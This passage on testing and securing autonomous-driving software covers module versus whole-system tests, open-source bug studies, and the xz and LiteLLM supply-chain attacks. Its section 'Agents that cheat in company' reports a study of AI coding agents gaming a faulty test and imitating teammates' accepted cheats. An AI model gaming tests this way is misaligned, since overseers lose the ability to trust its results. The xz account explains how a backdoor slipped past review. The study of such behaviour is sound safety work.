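The researchers also tried the reverse. They took 100 scenarios that Pylot had driven without trouble and added random errors to the output of one module at a time. The share of runs that then failed, averaged over three repeats, was:

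| Module and limits on the added error | Small error | Medium error | Large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: boxes altered by 10%, 20% or 50% | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Prediction: path points moved by 0.1, 0.5 or 1 metre | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning: path points moved by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 metres | 3% | 15% | 31% |

So tests of parts can also be too pessimistic. A detector whose boxes are 20% off would do badly on a strict accuracy test, but the car usually still drove safely, perhaps because many of the objects were far from its path. Wang and colleagues stress how rarely the errors led to failure. But half a metre of error in the forecasts made about one in six otherwise safe runs fail, which would be alarming in a real car.

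How much error a car can tolerate also depends on what it is doing. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on the kind of small computer a car might carry, connected it to a simulator and delayed some camera images until the software discarded them. With 10% of the images missing, a modular system completed 94% of its runs when following another vehicle, but only 55% when overtaking. A camera that meets a limit of 10% lost images could therefore still leave the car unfit to overtake.

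### Finding the part to repair

A crash in a whole-system test doesn't show engineers what to fix. This is the best argument for continuing to test parts, and much of the recent research is an attempt to connect the two kinds of test.

MoDitector searches for crashes caused by a chosen module. The simulator provides every object's true position, so the tool can measure each module's errors. It judges each module by the inputs that module received, so that a perception mistake isn't counted as a planning error. A planned path counts as a planning error only if it would hit an object at the position the earlier modules gave for it. The tool then favours scenarios with large errors in the chosen module and small ones elsewhere. On average, it found 216.7 crashes caused by the chosen module, while the best competing tool found 79.0.

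Developers can act on these crashes, but Wang and colleagues deliberately exclude any crash to which several modules contributed, because such crashes are hard to analyse and repair. Their method would probably exclude a crash like the one in Tempe.

Engineers also have to reproduce a failure before they can diagnose it, which can be hard. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used eight test generators to create 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The car crashed in 658 of them. They ran each of those 658 scenarios nine more times without changing anything, and only 471 of the crashes (72%) happened again in all nine reruns.

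In one scenario, the car avoided a crash in 16 of 20 runs. If the true chance of a crash is 20%, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five runs still have a 33% chance of missing it. Testers would need 14 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one crash.

Apollo's randomness comes from the timing of messages between its modules. The planner always gives the same output for the same input, but each module runs at its own pace, so a tiny delay can mean that the planner reads a slightly older position for another car. It then chooses a slightly different path, and the runs increasingly differ.

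DeFT uses the planner's consistency to make the failures repeatable. It records the messages between modules during a full run, works out which ones the planner probably read each time it made a plan, and feeds them to the planner alone. If the planner produces the same path as before, engineers have a repeatable test. This worked for the faulty plans behind all 658 crashes. DeFT also matched 224,888 of about 231,000 plans exactly, while no rerun of the whole system matched more than 1,814.

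These tests are very useful for debugging, but they don't replace the full run. They can show that a repaired planner no longer chooses the path that led to the crash, but not that the new path is safe, because the recorded road users won't react to it. DeFT also attributes the crash to the planner whenever the car crashed at a point on its planned path, even if the planner relied on a bad forecast that the space would be free.

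Speed is another reason to keep testing parts. Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours to simulate a little over 700 scenarios, roughly half an hour each. Nearly every network that failed offline also failed online, so it makes sense to reject bad networks with the faster offline test and run the online test only on the rest.

DeFT and MoDitector are not designed for crashes in which no single module is at fault. In *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shin (2026) proposes a way to check whether a set of tests would catch such crashes. Engineers would inject short faults into the messages between modules, such as a pedestrian missing from perception's output for one second, and run their whole-system tests. If a fault changes how the car drives but no test ends in a safety violation, the tests have a gap. Engineers would use an STPA hazard analysis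 to choose the faults, so that they concentrate on dangerous ones. The idea is promising, but Shin has not yet tried it, and the random variation that Huai and colleagues measured would make the results harder to interpret.

### When simulators disagree

Nearly all of these whole-system tests took place in simulators, and the result can depend on the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping network on the same three-bend, 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity's simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

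Such disagreements were common. When the researchers searched in a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the other simulators. Searching in two simulators at once raised this to 70%. They treat a failure that appears in every simulator as a true defect and one that appears in only some as a probable artefact. This is a sensible way to choose which failures to examine first, but ignoring the probable artefacts is risky. If one simulator models tyre grip better than the others, a failure that appears only there may be the one that would happen on a real road.

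Some simulators also leave out part of the car. Simple ones give the driving software the exact position of every object, while detailed ones generate lidar or camera data that the software has to interpret. A test in a simple simulator is therefore closer to a test of planning and control than to a test of the whole system.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) made use of this difference. They ran a sample of scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, then trained a classifier to predict when the two would give the same verdict. They used the simple simulator where the classifier predicted agreement and the detailed one otherwise. In tests of two driving systems, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same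 gains, so the disagreements must follow some pattern.

This result is more hopeful than the one for offline tests of steering networks, where nobody could find reliable conditions for agreement. But SimFusion's task is easier, because its predictions only have to save time during a search for failures, and a wrong one leads to a missed or false alarm. Using the same prediction to declare a car safe would require much more confidence.

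### Do end-to-end systems avoid the problem?

Training a single network end to end removes one source of the problem, because there is no separate planner that could use a detector's labels incorrectly. But the steering networks that did so badly online were also end-to-end, and their errors built up as the network interacted with the road.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, tested the open research systems InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. They first measured how quickly each car could brake and accelerate. They then built scenarios, such as merging into a road with priority traffic, in which a safe response was always possible. All four systems had safety problems, including accidents, traffic violations and drifting off the road. The same method had earlier exposed accidents and traffic violations in four modular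 autopilots.

InterFuser was also erratic. In one test, it had to merge from a standstill while another car approached from 11.3 metres away. Five identical runs produced four different outcomes: a safe wait, a safe merge and two kinds of crash. Some of this variation may come from the simulator, which could produce different sensor data for the same situation.

More strangely, InterFuser sometimes crashed when it had more free road ahead, even though it had merged safely with less. Testers normally assume that a system that passes a hard test will pass an easier version of it, and that assumption would have led them to miss several of InterFuser's crashes.

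The four autopilots are far less capable than the systems that companies put on roads. Their top speeds were between 14 and 23 km/h, so the results are weak evidence about how safe Tesla's or Wayve's software is. The results still show that training a system as one network is not enough to make its behaviour consistent.

Most of these systems still have interfaces between separate parts. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive all pass the network's output to a conventional controller, which calculates how hard to accelerate or brake. End-to-end systems also rely on cameras that deliver images on time. When Yuan and Kurdahi increased the share of lost images from 1% to 10%, the success rate of a simple end-to-end network on sharp turns fell from 98% to 85%.

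### Agents that cheat in company

The parts of a system can also be AI agents that work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or it could break the instructions and cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

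When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Of the agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents ran on the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so an evaluator who tested the model alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

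Some of the difference between agents in teams and agents working alone came from the instructions rather than from working in a team. Team members read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid showed that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, so a better test of single agents would have caught this.

Another experiment added an AI reviewer. Judged by itself, the reviewer was excellent, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it, about a third, went on to cheat.

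Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The effect also varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

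These differences appeared when Vaid gave individual agents a record with a cheat already in it, so evaluators can sometimes find such a weakness without assembling a whole team, as long as they know what the agent will see on the team.

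## Apollo, Autoware and openpilot: bugs and borrowed code in open-source driving software

Anyone can download and read the code of the driving systems Autoware, openpilot and Apollo, the Baidu system whose crashes Huai and colleagues reran nine times each. The systems' developers discuss and repair faults largely in public, so outsiders can study what goes wrong.

Apollo and Autoware are complete modular systems aimed at Level 4. A university or small company that uses them doesn't have to write perception, planning and control from scratch. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) notes that both researchers and companies often adopt them. By 2019, Baidu had agreements with Volvo and Ford to mass-produce cars that use Apollo. Researchers still put it in real cars, such as the Hongqi electric car in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and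 Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026). Autoware is run by the Autoware Foundation, whose members have included Intel, Hitachi and LG. The US Department of Transportation chose Autoware for a research platform.

The third system, openpilot, does much less. It is a Level 2 driver-assistance system from comma.ai that people install in their own cars. It steers within the lane, keeps a distance from the car ahead and monitors the driver. In its release notes for *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai mentions a fleet of 20,000 users.

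Apollo and Autoware are large programs. In mid-2019, Apollo had about 345,000 lines of C++ and Python and Autoware had about 179,000, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020). *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a higher count for that summer's version of Apollo, 621,324 lines, probably because it includes comments and blank lines.

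### What developers had to repair

Garcia and colleagues went through the history of Apollo and Autoware up to July 2019, which contained 16,851 commits, or recorded changes to the code. They searched the accepted contributions for words such as "fix" and "bug", and two researchers classified each repair independently. They ended up with 499 bugs:

| Root cause | Apollo | Autoware | Share of all bugs |
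|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 74 | 65 | 27.9% |
| Wrong configuration | 34 | 102 | 27.3% |
| Wrong documentation | 36 | 13 | 9.8% |
| Wrong value given to a variable | 25 | 22 | 9.4% |
| Misused interface | 6 | 5 | 2.2% |
| Everything else | 68 | 49 | 23.4% |

Planning had the most bugs, with 135 of the 499, followed by perception with 83 and localisation with 57. Planning also had 90 of the 140 bugs that directly affected how the car drove. Researchers had concentrated on testing object detection, which had only 55 bugs, so they were neglecting planning.

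Of the 136 configuration bugs, 79 stopped the software from compiling or installing, which kept the faulty version off the road. But 13 crashed the software or one of its components, and three affected the car's speed control. Many of Autoware's build problems came from changes in other people's code. For example, Autoware's developers had to make major changes to stay compatible with a new version of ROS (Robot Operating System), the open-source framework that carries messages between Autoware's modules.

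Interactions between parts may often cause trouble despite the low figure for misused interfaces, because that category covers programming slips such as calling a function with the wrong parameters. Uber's rule of discarding an object's history when its label changed, for example, would probably have counted as a wrong algorithm. The data also include only the bugs that developers noticed and fixed.

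*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a later study by Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), gives a better idea of how often the connections fail. The researchers classified 1,331 repairs made to the same two systems up to November 2023. Repairs to how modules work together made up 6.5% of the total and 12.4% of those in Apollo. Configuration repairs made up 7.3% of the total, and updates to outside libraries 3.6%. The researchers also counted 166 corrections to how code called other functions. They recommend more integration testing, which they consider badly understudied.

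Even these figures probably understate the problem. To keep the classification manageable, Chen and colleagues included only repairs confined to a single file, but fixing a mismatch between two modules often requires changes to both.

One of the repaired faults was a single line in Autoware. The software received signals from its own perception module and from an outside source, and it was supposed to erase the latest perception message if that message was too old. Instead, it erased the outside source's message and kept the outdated one. The faulty line ran only when messages arrived late, so a test in which they arrived on time would have passed.

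Developers can also connect working parts incorrectly. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025), 19% of the interaction bugs came from mistakes in how developers linked a robot's programs.

### Twenty-eight models in ordinary code

Peng and colleagues found 28 learned models in Apollo 5.0. Some detect traffic lights, lanes or obstacles, and others predict where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will go. Ordinary code selects which model to use, prepares its input and corrects its output. For instance, Apollo had four models for detecting obstacles with cameras, and a developer chose one in a configuration file. Choosing an outdated model could therefore make the car less safe even if no one changed the code.

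The code around a model can also change its result. Suppose Apollo's traffic-light model gives a red light a 45% chance of being red, 30% yellow, 15% green and 10% unknown. A test of the model alone might count this as correct, because red is the most likely colour. But by default, Apollo's code accepts a colour only if its probability is above 50%, so it records the light as unknown.

A tracker then checks which colour the light was showing a moment earlier and may restore it. This helps when a lorry briefly blocks the camera, but it could also preserve the old colour just after the light has changed. Engineers have to test the model, the threshold and the tracker together to find out whether that happens.

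Apollo's developers had automated tests that ran on every new build, but the tests covered only 33.9% of the functions, 21.5% of the lines and 13.3% of the branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. Coverage was considerably higher for the perception module. The developers told Peng and colleagues that they had put extra effort into perception because later modules depend on its output.

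Coverage is still a useful measure for the ordinary code around a neural network. If no test runs the line that restores an old traffic-light colour, the tests can't show whether it works. That line may also run very often during a drive. In a ten-second replay of a real drive, about 700 perception and prediction functions ran an average of nearly 2,000 times each.

These figures are from 2020. They leave out Baidu's road tests, which would have run much more of the code, although road tests rarely show which branches ran.

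### The library below the library

Developers of driving software also rely on code that other people wrote. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed people who build autonomous systems. Of the 32 who answered a question about bugs, a quarter had found bugs that came from reused software. They mentioned incompatible versions and old bugs nobody had fixed.

A direct dependency is outside code that the developers chose to use. An indirect dependency is code that a direct dependency needs, and it may have dependencies of its own.

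Apollo's prediction module depends on some software libraries directly and on others through them. The module uses a component called CruiseMLPEvaluator to forecast what a vehicle in a lane will do next. Code that Peng and colleagues reproduce shows this component calling PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to load a trained model. Standard versions of PyTorch for desktop and server processors include FBGEMM, a library for fast low-precision arithmetic. FBGEMM in turn uses AsmJit, which generates machine code while a program is running. Because the dependency on AsmJit is indirect, a developer could write the whole prediction module without knowing about it.

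A flaw in AsmJit might not affect the car. FBGEMM is meant for low-precision arithmetic, and a model that uses ordinary precision may never call it. Security engineers use the term "reachability" for whether a program can call the flawed function.

Developers sometimes copy a library's source code into their own project. Apollo and Autoware both contain code from RTKLIB, an open-source library that makes satellite positioning more precise. If RTKLIB's developers fix a bug, the copies don't change until someone updates them. A scanner that relies on a project's list of packages may also miss the copies.

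Old dependencies can be hard to find. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, had to rebuild past versions of the driving software before they could analyse them. Some download links no longer worked and some libraries no longer had maintainers, so the researchers had to look for replacements and, in some cases, reverse-engineer the missing code.

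### What the 2025 audits found

Cheng and colleagues used CodeQL, a tool that turns source code into a database and searches it for patterns that often cause security problems. They analysed versions 3.0 to 9.0 of Apollo, versions of Autoware from May 2023 to March 2024, and the simulator AirSim. The most common weakness, accounting for 59.6% of the alerts, was integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it.

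In Apollo's copy of RTKLIB, CodeQL reported an average of 14.9 errors per version, nearly as many as the 16.9 in the folder with all of Apollo's main modules. Errors are CodeQL's more serious kind of alert. Weaknesses typically lasted more than six months. Errors in the code that Apollo brings in during the build process fell by 51 in version 9.0, and newer libraries seem to have helped.

Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, focused on outside libraries. They checked each project's dependencies against databases of known flaws twice, once with the commercial scanner Semgrep and once with Grype and Microsoft's sbom-tool. The sbom-tool writes a software bill of materials, a list of everything in the program, and Grype looks up each item. The paper doesn't give the exact versions of the driving software.

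| System | Dependencies Semgrep checked | Flaws found by Semgrep | Flaws found by Grype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1,515 | 91 (15 critical, 37 high, 29 medium, 10 low) | 84 (10 critical, 35 high, 29 medium, 10 low) |
| openpilot | 314 | 1 | 3 (1 high, 2 medium) |
| Autoware Core | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Autoware's clean result means very little because Semgrep found no dependencies to check, although Autoware has some, including ROS. The more likely explanation is that Semgrep didn't recognise how Autoware lists its libraries, though Haque and colleagues suggest that Autoware's code may be smaller or more self-contained.

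The one flaw that Semgrep found in openpilot was reachable. Semgrep also sorted Apollo's 91 findings into reachable, unreachable and needing review, but Haque and colleagues don't report how many fell into each group. The number of reachable flaws would be far more informative than the total.

### From an alert to a hazard

A flawed library can endanger someone on the road only if the program calls the flawed function, an attacker or an unlucky input triggers the flaw, and the result changes how the car drives. A scanner that matches version numbers against a database doesn't check any of these conditions.

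Many of Apollo's alerts probably fail the last condition. The examples Haque and colleagues name are JavaScript packages, and Cheng and colleagues note that driving projects use JavaScript for their user interfaces. One critical flaw is in ejs, a package that fills in templates for web pages. The flaw scores 93.5% on a scale that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw somewhere in the next 30 days. That is a good reason to update ejs, but the score doesn't measure whether the flaw affects Apollo's driving, such as its braking for a pedestrian.

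Such flaws can still matter indirectly. Another package on the list, tar-fs, unpacks archives, and a malicious archive can make it overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. If that happened on a machine that builds the driving software, an attacker might be able to alter that software.

Semgrep calls a flaw unreachable if a project includes the vulnerable version of a library but doesn't use the vulnerable code. In 2022, the company checked 1,000 popular projects and reported that only 31 of 1,614 alerts, or 1.9%, were for reachable flaws. At that rate, Apollo would have about two reachable flaws. But Semgrep sells reachability analysis, and its sample didn't include C++, the main language of driving software.

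Semgrep's scanner generally doesn't examine the source code of a project's dependencies to see what other packages they call. In the PyTorch example, it could detect Apollo calling a flawed function in PyTorch, but would normally miss PyTorch calling a flawed function in one of its own dependencies. "Unreachable" therefore means that the scanner found no direct route to the flaw. Semgrep acknowledges that even a reachable flaw may be harmless, because other code may reject the dangerous input before it reaches the flawed function.

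Scans of the projects' own code are just as hard to interpret. In Apollo, Flawfinder and Bandit together raised 725 alerts, while Semgrep raised 71. In openpilot, Bandit alone raised 1,179, mostly for poor handling of unexpected conditions. Bandit puts every Python "assert" statement in that category, and programmers routinely use these statements to check results in tests, so many of the alerts may be harmless. Haque and colleagues list 1,179 "vulnerable files" in openpilot but analysed only 481 files, so the figure is evidently a count of alerts.

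A real fault can also be very unlikely to cause harm. Cheng and colleagues found one in Autoware, in code that added the position of a rectangle's left edge to its width to check that the rectangle didn't extend beyond a camera image. If the sum was too large to store, it would wrap round to a small number and pass the check. With the usual 32-bit numbers, the sum would have to exceed 4 billion, and camera images are only a few thousand pixels wide, so only corrupt or malicious data could cause this. The repair was still worthwhile because it was easy and the same kind of mistake has caused serious security flaws elsewhere.

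The developers' response shows that they took this report seriously. Cheng and colleagues treat the response as evidence that such weaknesses have a tangible impact on driving systems, but nobody measured any effect on how a car drove.

No scanner of this kind would have flagged the fault in Uber's car, because these tools search for known flaws and suspicious patterns, and a rule that discards an object's history can be secure code. A low count of warnings is therefore weak evidence of safe driving, and the warnings themselves are mainly things to investigate.

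### What outsiders can't inspect

These results can't be applied directly to Waymo or Tesla, whose code is closed. Haque and colleagues expect such companies to have dedicated security staff, tighter control over their hardware and more thorough quality checks. That is plausible, but outsiders can't count the companies' bugs or see which libraries they use. Even a car based on public code may be hard to inspect, because Apollo's licence, Apache 2.0, lets companies modify the software without publishing their changes.

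Outsiders can report problems they find in open-source code. Cheng and colleagues submitted two to Autoware and four to Apollo. Autoware's developers fixed both within a month, but the researchers report no fixes from Apollo. Chen and colleagues found that Autoware accepted more contributions from people around the world, while Apollo's maintainers tended to accept those from Baidu employees. Accepting code from outsiders brings in more people to fix faults, but it could also let someone add one on purpose.

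## The xz backdoor and the rules on tracking open-source code

In February 2024, someone with a trusted position in the open-source project xz Utils added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. xz Utils is a set of tools and a library for compressing files. Nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Apollo and Autoware normally run on Ubuntu. Nothing suggests that the attacker was targeting cars, but the backdoor got past the checks that carmakers also rely on when they use open-source code.

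### How a stranger became a maintainer

A maintainer decides which changes go into a project. Lasse Collin led the design of the xz format in the 2000s and was still its maintainer years later. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how he came to share the role.

A user called Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement in October 2021, and more followed. In spring 2022, two other accounts began complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, so the accounts were probably fake. Collin replied that his time was limited and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". By the end of 2022, Tan could add code directly and, as co-maintainer, didn't need anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

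Most of Tan's work was ordinary and useful. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight of the recorded changes. Anyone who judged Tan by two years of contributions had good reason to trust the next one, and the attacker presumably made them to earn that trust.

### Why the altered library passed its tests

Tan released the altered version on 24 February 2024. It still compressed and decompressed files correctly, which is what a compression library's functional tests check. The hidden code targeted a different program, which handles remote logins. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the code acted only under narrow conditions and stayed inactive in some debugging setups. A functional test compares an output with the expected one, so it won't find extra behaviour unless the testers happen to trigger it and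 look where it occurs.

Xz was an indirect dependency of the login program, OpenSSH, like AsmJit in Apollo. OpenSSH's developers had never chosen to use xz, but Debian and several other Linux distributors had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, which manages a computer's background programs, and a systemd library needed xz.

In early March, a memory-checking tool began reporting errors caused by the hidden code in the new version. Users expected Tan to deal with them, so Tan published a fix as a distraction, then quietly updated the hidden code to remove the real cause. A year earlier, Tan had also arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service.

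Reading the source code would probably not have helped either. Open-source projects usually keep their source in a public repository, which records every change, and publish separate release packages for others to install. The two often differ slightly because tools add files when they prepare a release. Tan put most of the hidden code in the repository, disguised as sample files for testing, although no test used them. The instructions that built this code into the library were only in the release package, so a reviewer could have read all the ordinary source code without seeing them.

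Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, found the backdoor by chance. He noticed that remote logins on a Debian system were using a lot of processing power. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March, almost five weeks after the release. By then, the altered library had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

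### The same gap in an AI package

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions that stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the package's source repository was clean. The attackers had uploaded their versions straight to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. As with xz, the code that people could review differed from the code they installed.

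LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner for finding dangerous dependencies, which LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. Somebody had already compromised Trivy.

Luck again played a large part in the discovery. A bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the package had arrived as an indirect dependency of a code editor plugin.

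PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads of the altered LiteLLM versions in 2 hours 32 minutes, while FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 47,000 in 46 minutes. The altered versions spread quickly because so many projects install the newest version. Of the 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, 88% allowed the altered versions.

PyPI recommends two defences. A lock file fixes the exact version of each package and records a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A cooldown makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid the compromised LiteLLM release, which PyPI quarantined within hours, but far too short to avoid the xz backdoor. Carmakers that freeze their software months before release get much the same protection, but they also keep old flaws for longer.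 PyPI warns that cooldowns shouldn't delay security fixes.

### What a bill of materials records

After each attack, companies urgently needed to know whether they had the altered versions, which a software bill of materials is meant to show. In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set out its minimum contents: the supplier, name and version of each component, any other identifiers, how the components depend on one another, who compiled the list and when.

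With complete lists, a company could have searched its products for xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 within minutes of Freund's message, instead of having engineers inspect each system. This would especially help a carmaker with dozens of computers in each model and several software suppliers.

Before Freund's message, the same list would have shown only a genuine release of a respected library, published by its official maintainer. A scanner would have found no known flaw in that version, and a checksum would have matched because the altered file was the official one.

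Comparing the release with its source is a better test. After it was attacked, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier versions on PyPI with their source and confirmed that they all matched. For xz, the comparison would also have turned up many legitimate extra files, and someone would have had to notice that one extra file differed from the usual copy.

Even a perfect software bill of materials for a car would list only the software in the car. FutureSearch encountered the malware in a programmer's editor, and LiteLLM's security problem began with a scanner in its release process. An attacker could use either tool to change the finished product, but neither would appear in the product's bill of materials.

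The lists are even less useful for learned software. Two cars could have identical lists of packages but brake differently because their networks have different weights, the numbers a network learns in training. An ordinary list also leaves out the training data and the settings used to build the program, and the xz attack depended on the build. Newer versions of the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have optional fields for models, datasets and build steps. These would help engineers find which cars contain a network trained on a faulty dataset, but they wouldn't reveal the fault. In Koopman's example of the orange shirts, the entry could name the dataset correctly without mentioning what the pedestrians were wearing.

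### The American rule on where code comes from

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bars the sale of passenger cars containing certain software from companies that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. The ban covers software for communicating with the outside world and for automated driving systems. It begins with model year 2027, and a similar ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030.

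The department originally proposed that companies submit a bill of materials. The final rule dropped this and lets them choose how to document their checks, though they have to keep the records for ten years.

Open-source software is exempt if anyone can obtain all of the source code, change it and pass it on. The exemption ends if a company modifies the code for proprietary purposes and doesn't share the result. This matters for Apollo because Baidu, which publishes it, is Chinese. On a plain reading, a carmaker could use Apollo unmodified, but it would lose the exemption if it made private changes, which Apollo's licence allows.

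This makes some sense, since outsiders can examine shared code. But xz met the same definition of open source, and examining its code was not enough. A rule based on nationality would not have helped against Jia Tan either, because nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

### The European law that leaves out cars

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, deals more directly with third-party code. Manufacturers of products with digital elements must take care when they use third-party components, including open-source ones, and must handle security flaws throughout a support period. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to the maintainer and share any fix they have written.

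They must also draw up a bill of materials, but it only has to cover "top-level dependencies". This is a serious limit because such a list for the modified OpenSSH could have included the systemd library but left out xz.

The Act entered into force in December 2024. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of its other duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

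The Act does not cover cars. Article 2 excludes products covered by Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's general safety law for motor vehicles and the systems and components designed for them. Lawmakers left vehicle cybersecurity to the separate rules for approving whole vehicles. The Act can still cover a home charger or a general-purpose operating system, so carmakers may benefit from it indirectly when they use such products.

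### Code that nobody wrote for a car

Carmakers use ISO 26262, a voluntary standard, to judge whether an open-source library is good enough to help control a car's brakes, a question that none of these rules covers. Developers are generally expected to follow the standard's process from the first requirement onwards, and few open-source projects have done so.

Part 8 of the standard lets carmakers qualify an existing software component. They need a specification of what the component does, how it behaves when something goes wrong, what it depends on and which errors are known. They must then show that it meets its requirements in normal and faulty conditions and has no known error that could violate a safety requirement. The standard also allows a "proven in use" argument based on a long service record, but that record must come from a sufficiently similar use.

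This works reasonably well for a small library with clear documentation. It's much harder for something like Linux, where nobody wrote a complete specification and the code keeps changing. In 2024 ISO published a further document, ISO/PAS 8926, for developers who want to use existing software in a safety-related system when it wasn't written to ISO 26262. The additional evidence they need depends on how complex the software is and how much is known about its development, so a simple, well-documented library needs less than a large one of uncertain origin. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard, before the industry has fully agreed.

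Both documents are mainly about mistakes. The altered xz could probably have met many of their requirements, because it worked as described and had no known dangerous errors. Carmakers need separate security work to deal with sabotage.

Qualification also applies to a particular version. When a library's developers fix a flaw, the carmaker has to decide whether its old evidence still holds for the new version, and carmakers face this decision more and more often.

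### More flaws than anyone can fix

Security researchers record publicly known flaws in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site. A separate count gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports a similar rise in Google's figures, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

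VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Many of these flaws may have been there for years, so the software has not necessarily become worse. Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of the flaws. If that share holds while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws will double too.

Repairs are not keeping up with the discovery of flaws. The best public figures come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude models to look for flaws in important software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 findings but only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Between early September and early November, the project added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

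That comparison is too harsh. Most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone, so nobody could have fixed them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also concludes that only part of VulnCheck's criticism is justified. Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) gives more useful numbers for the same date. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws. Even by these figures, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

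VulnCheck's point about who checks the findings is better supported. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% as real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says that 19 of the first 34 he assessed weren't vulnerabilities and that he confirmed six as low-severity. Stenberg had to read all 34 to find those six, though one project can't show how accurate the reports are in general.

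Maintainers also have less time now to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the period before the company publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic presents this as a response to the use of AI to find flaws, and it's a fair point that attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. But 30 days is very short for a carmaker, which has to wait for the maintainer to write the repair, then add it, test the whole car's software again and send out an update.

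### Whether open code is easier to trust

Given xz and LiteLLM, a carmaker might prefer to buy closed software from a company it can sue. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a 2025 US government meeting on software supply chains said customers have to trust the vendor of closed software, whereas trust in open software rests on the source code and the process that delivered it.

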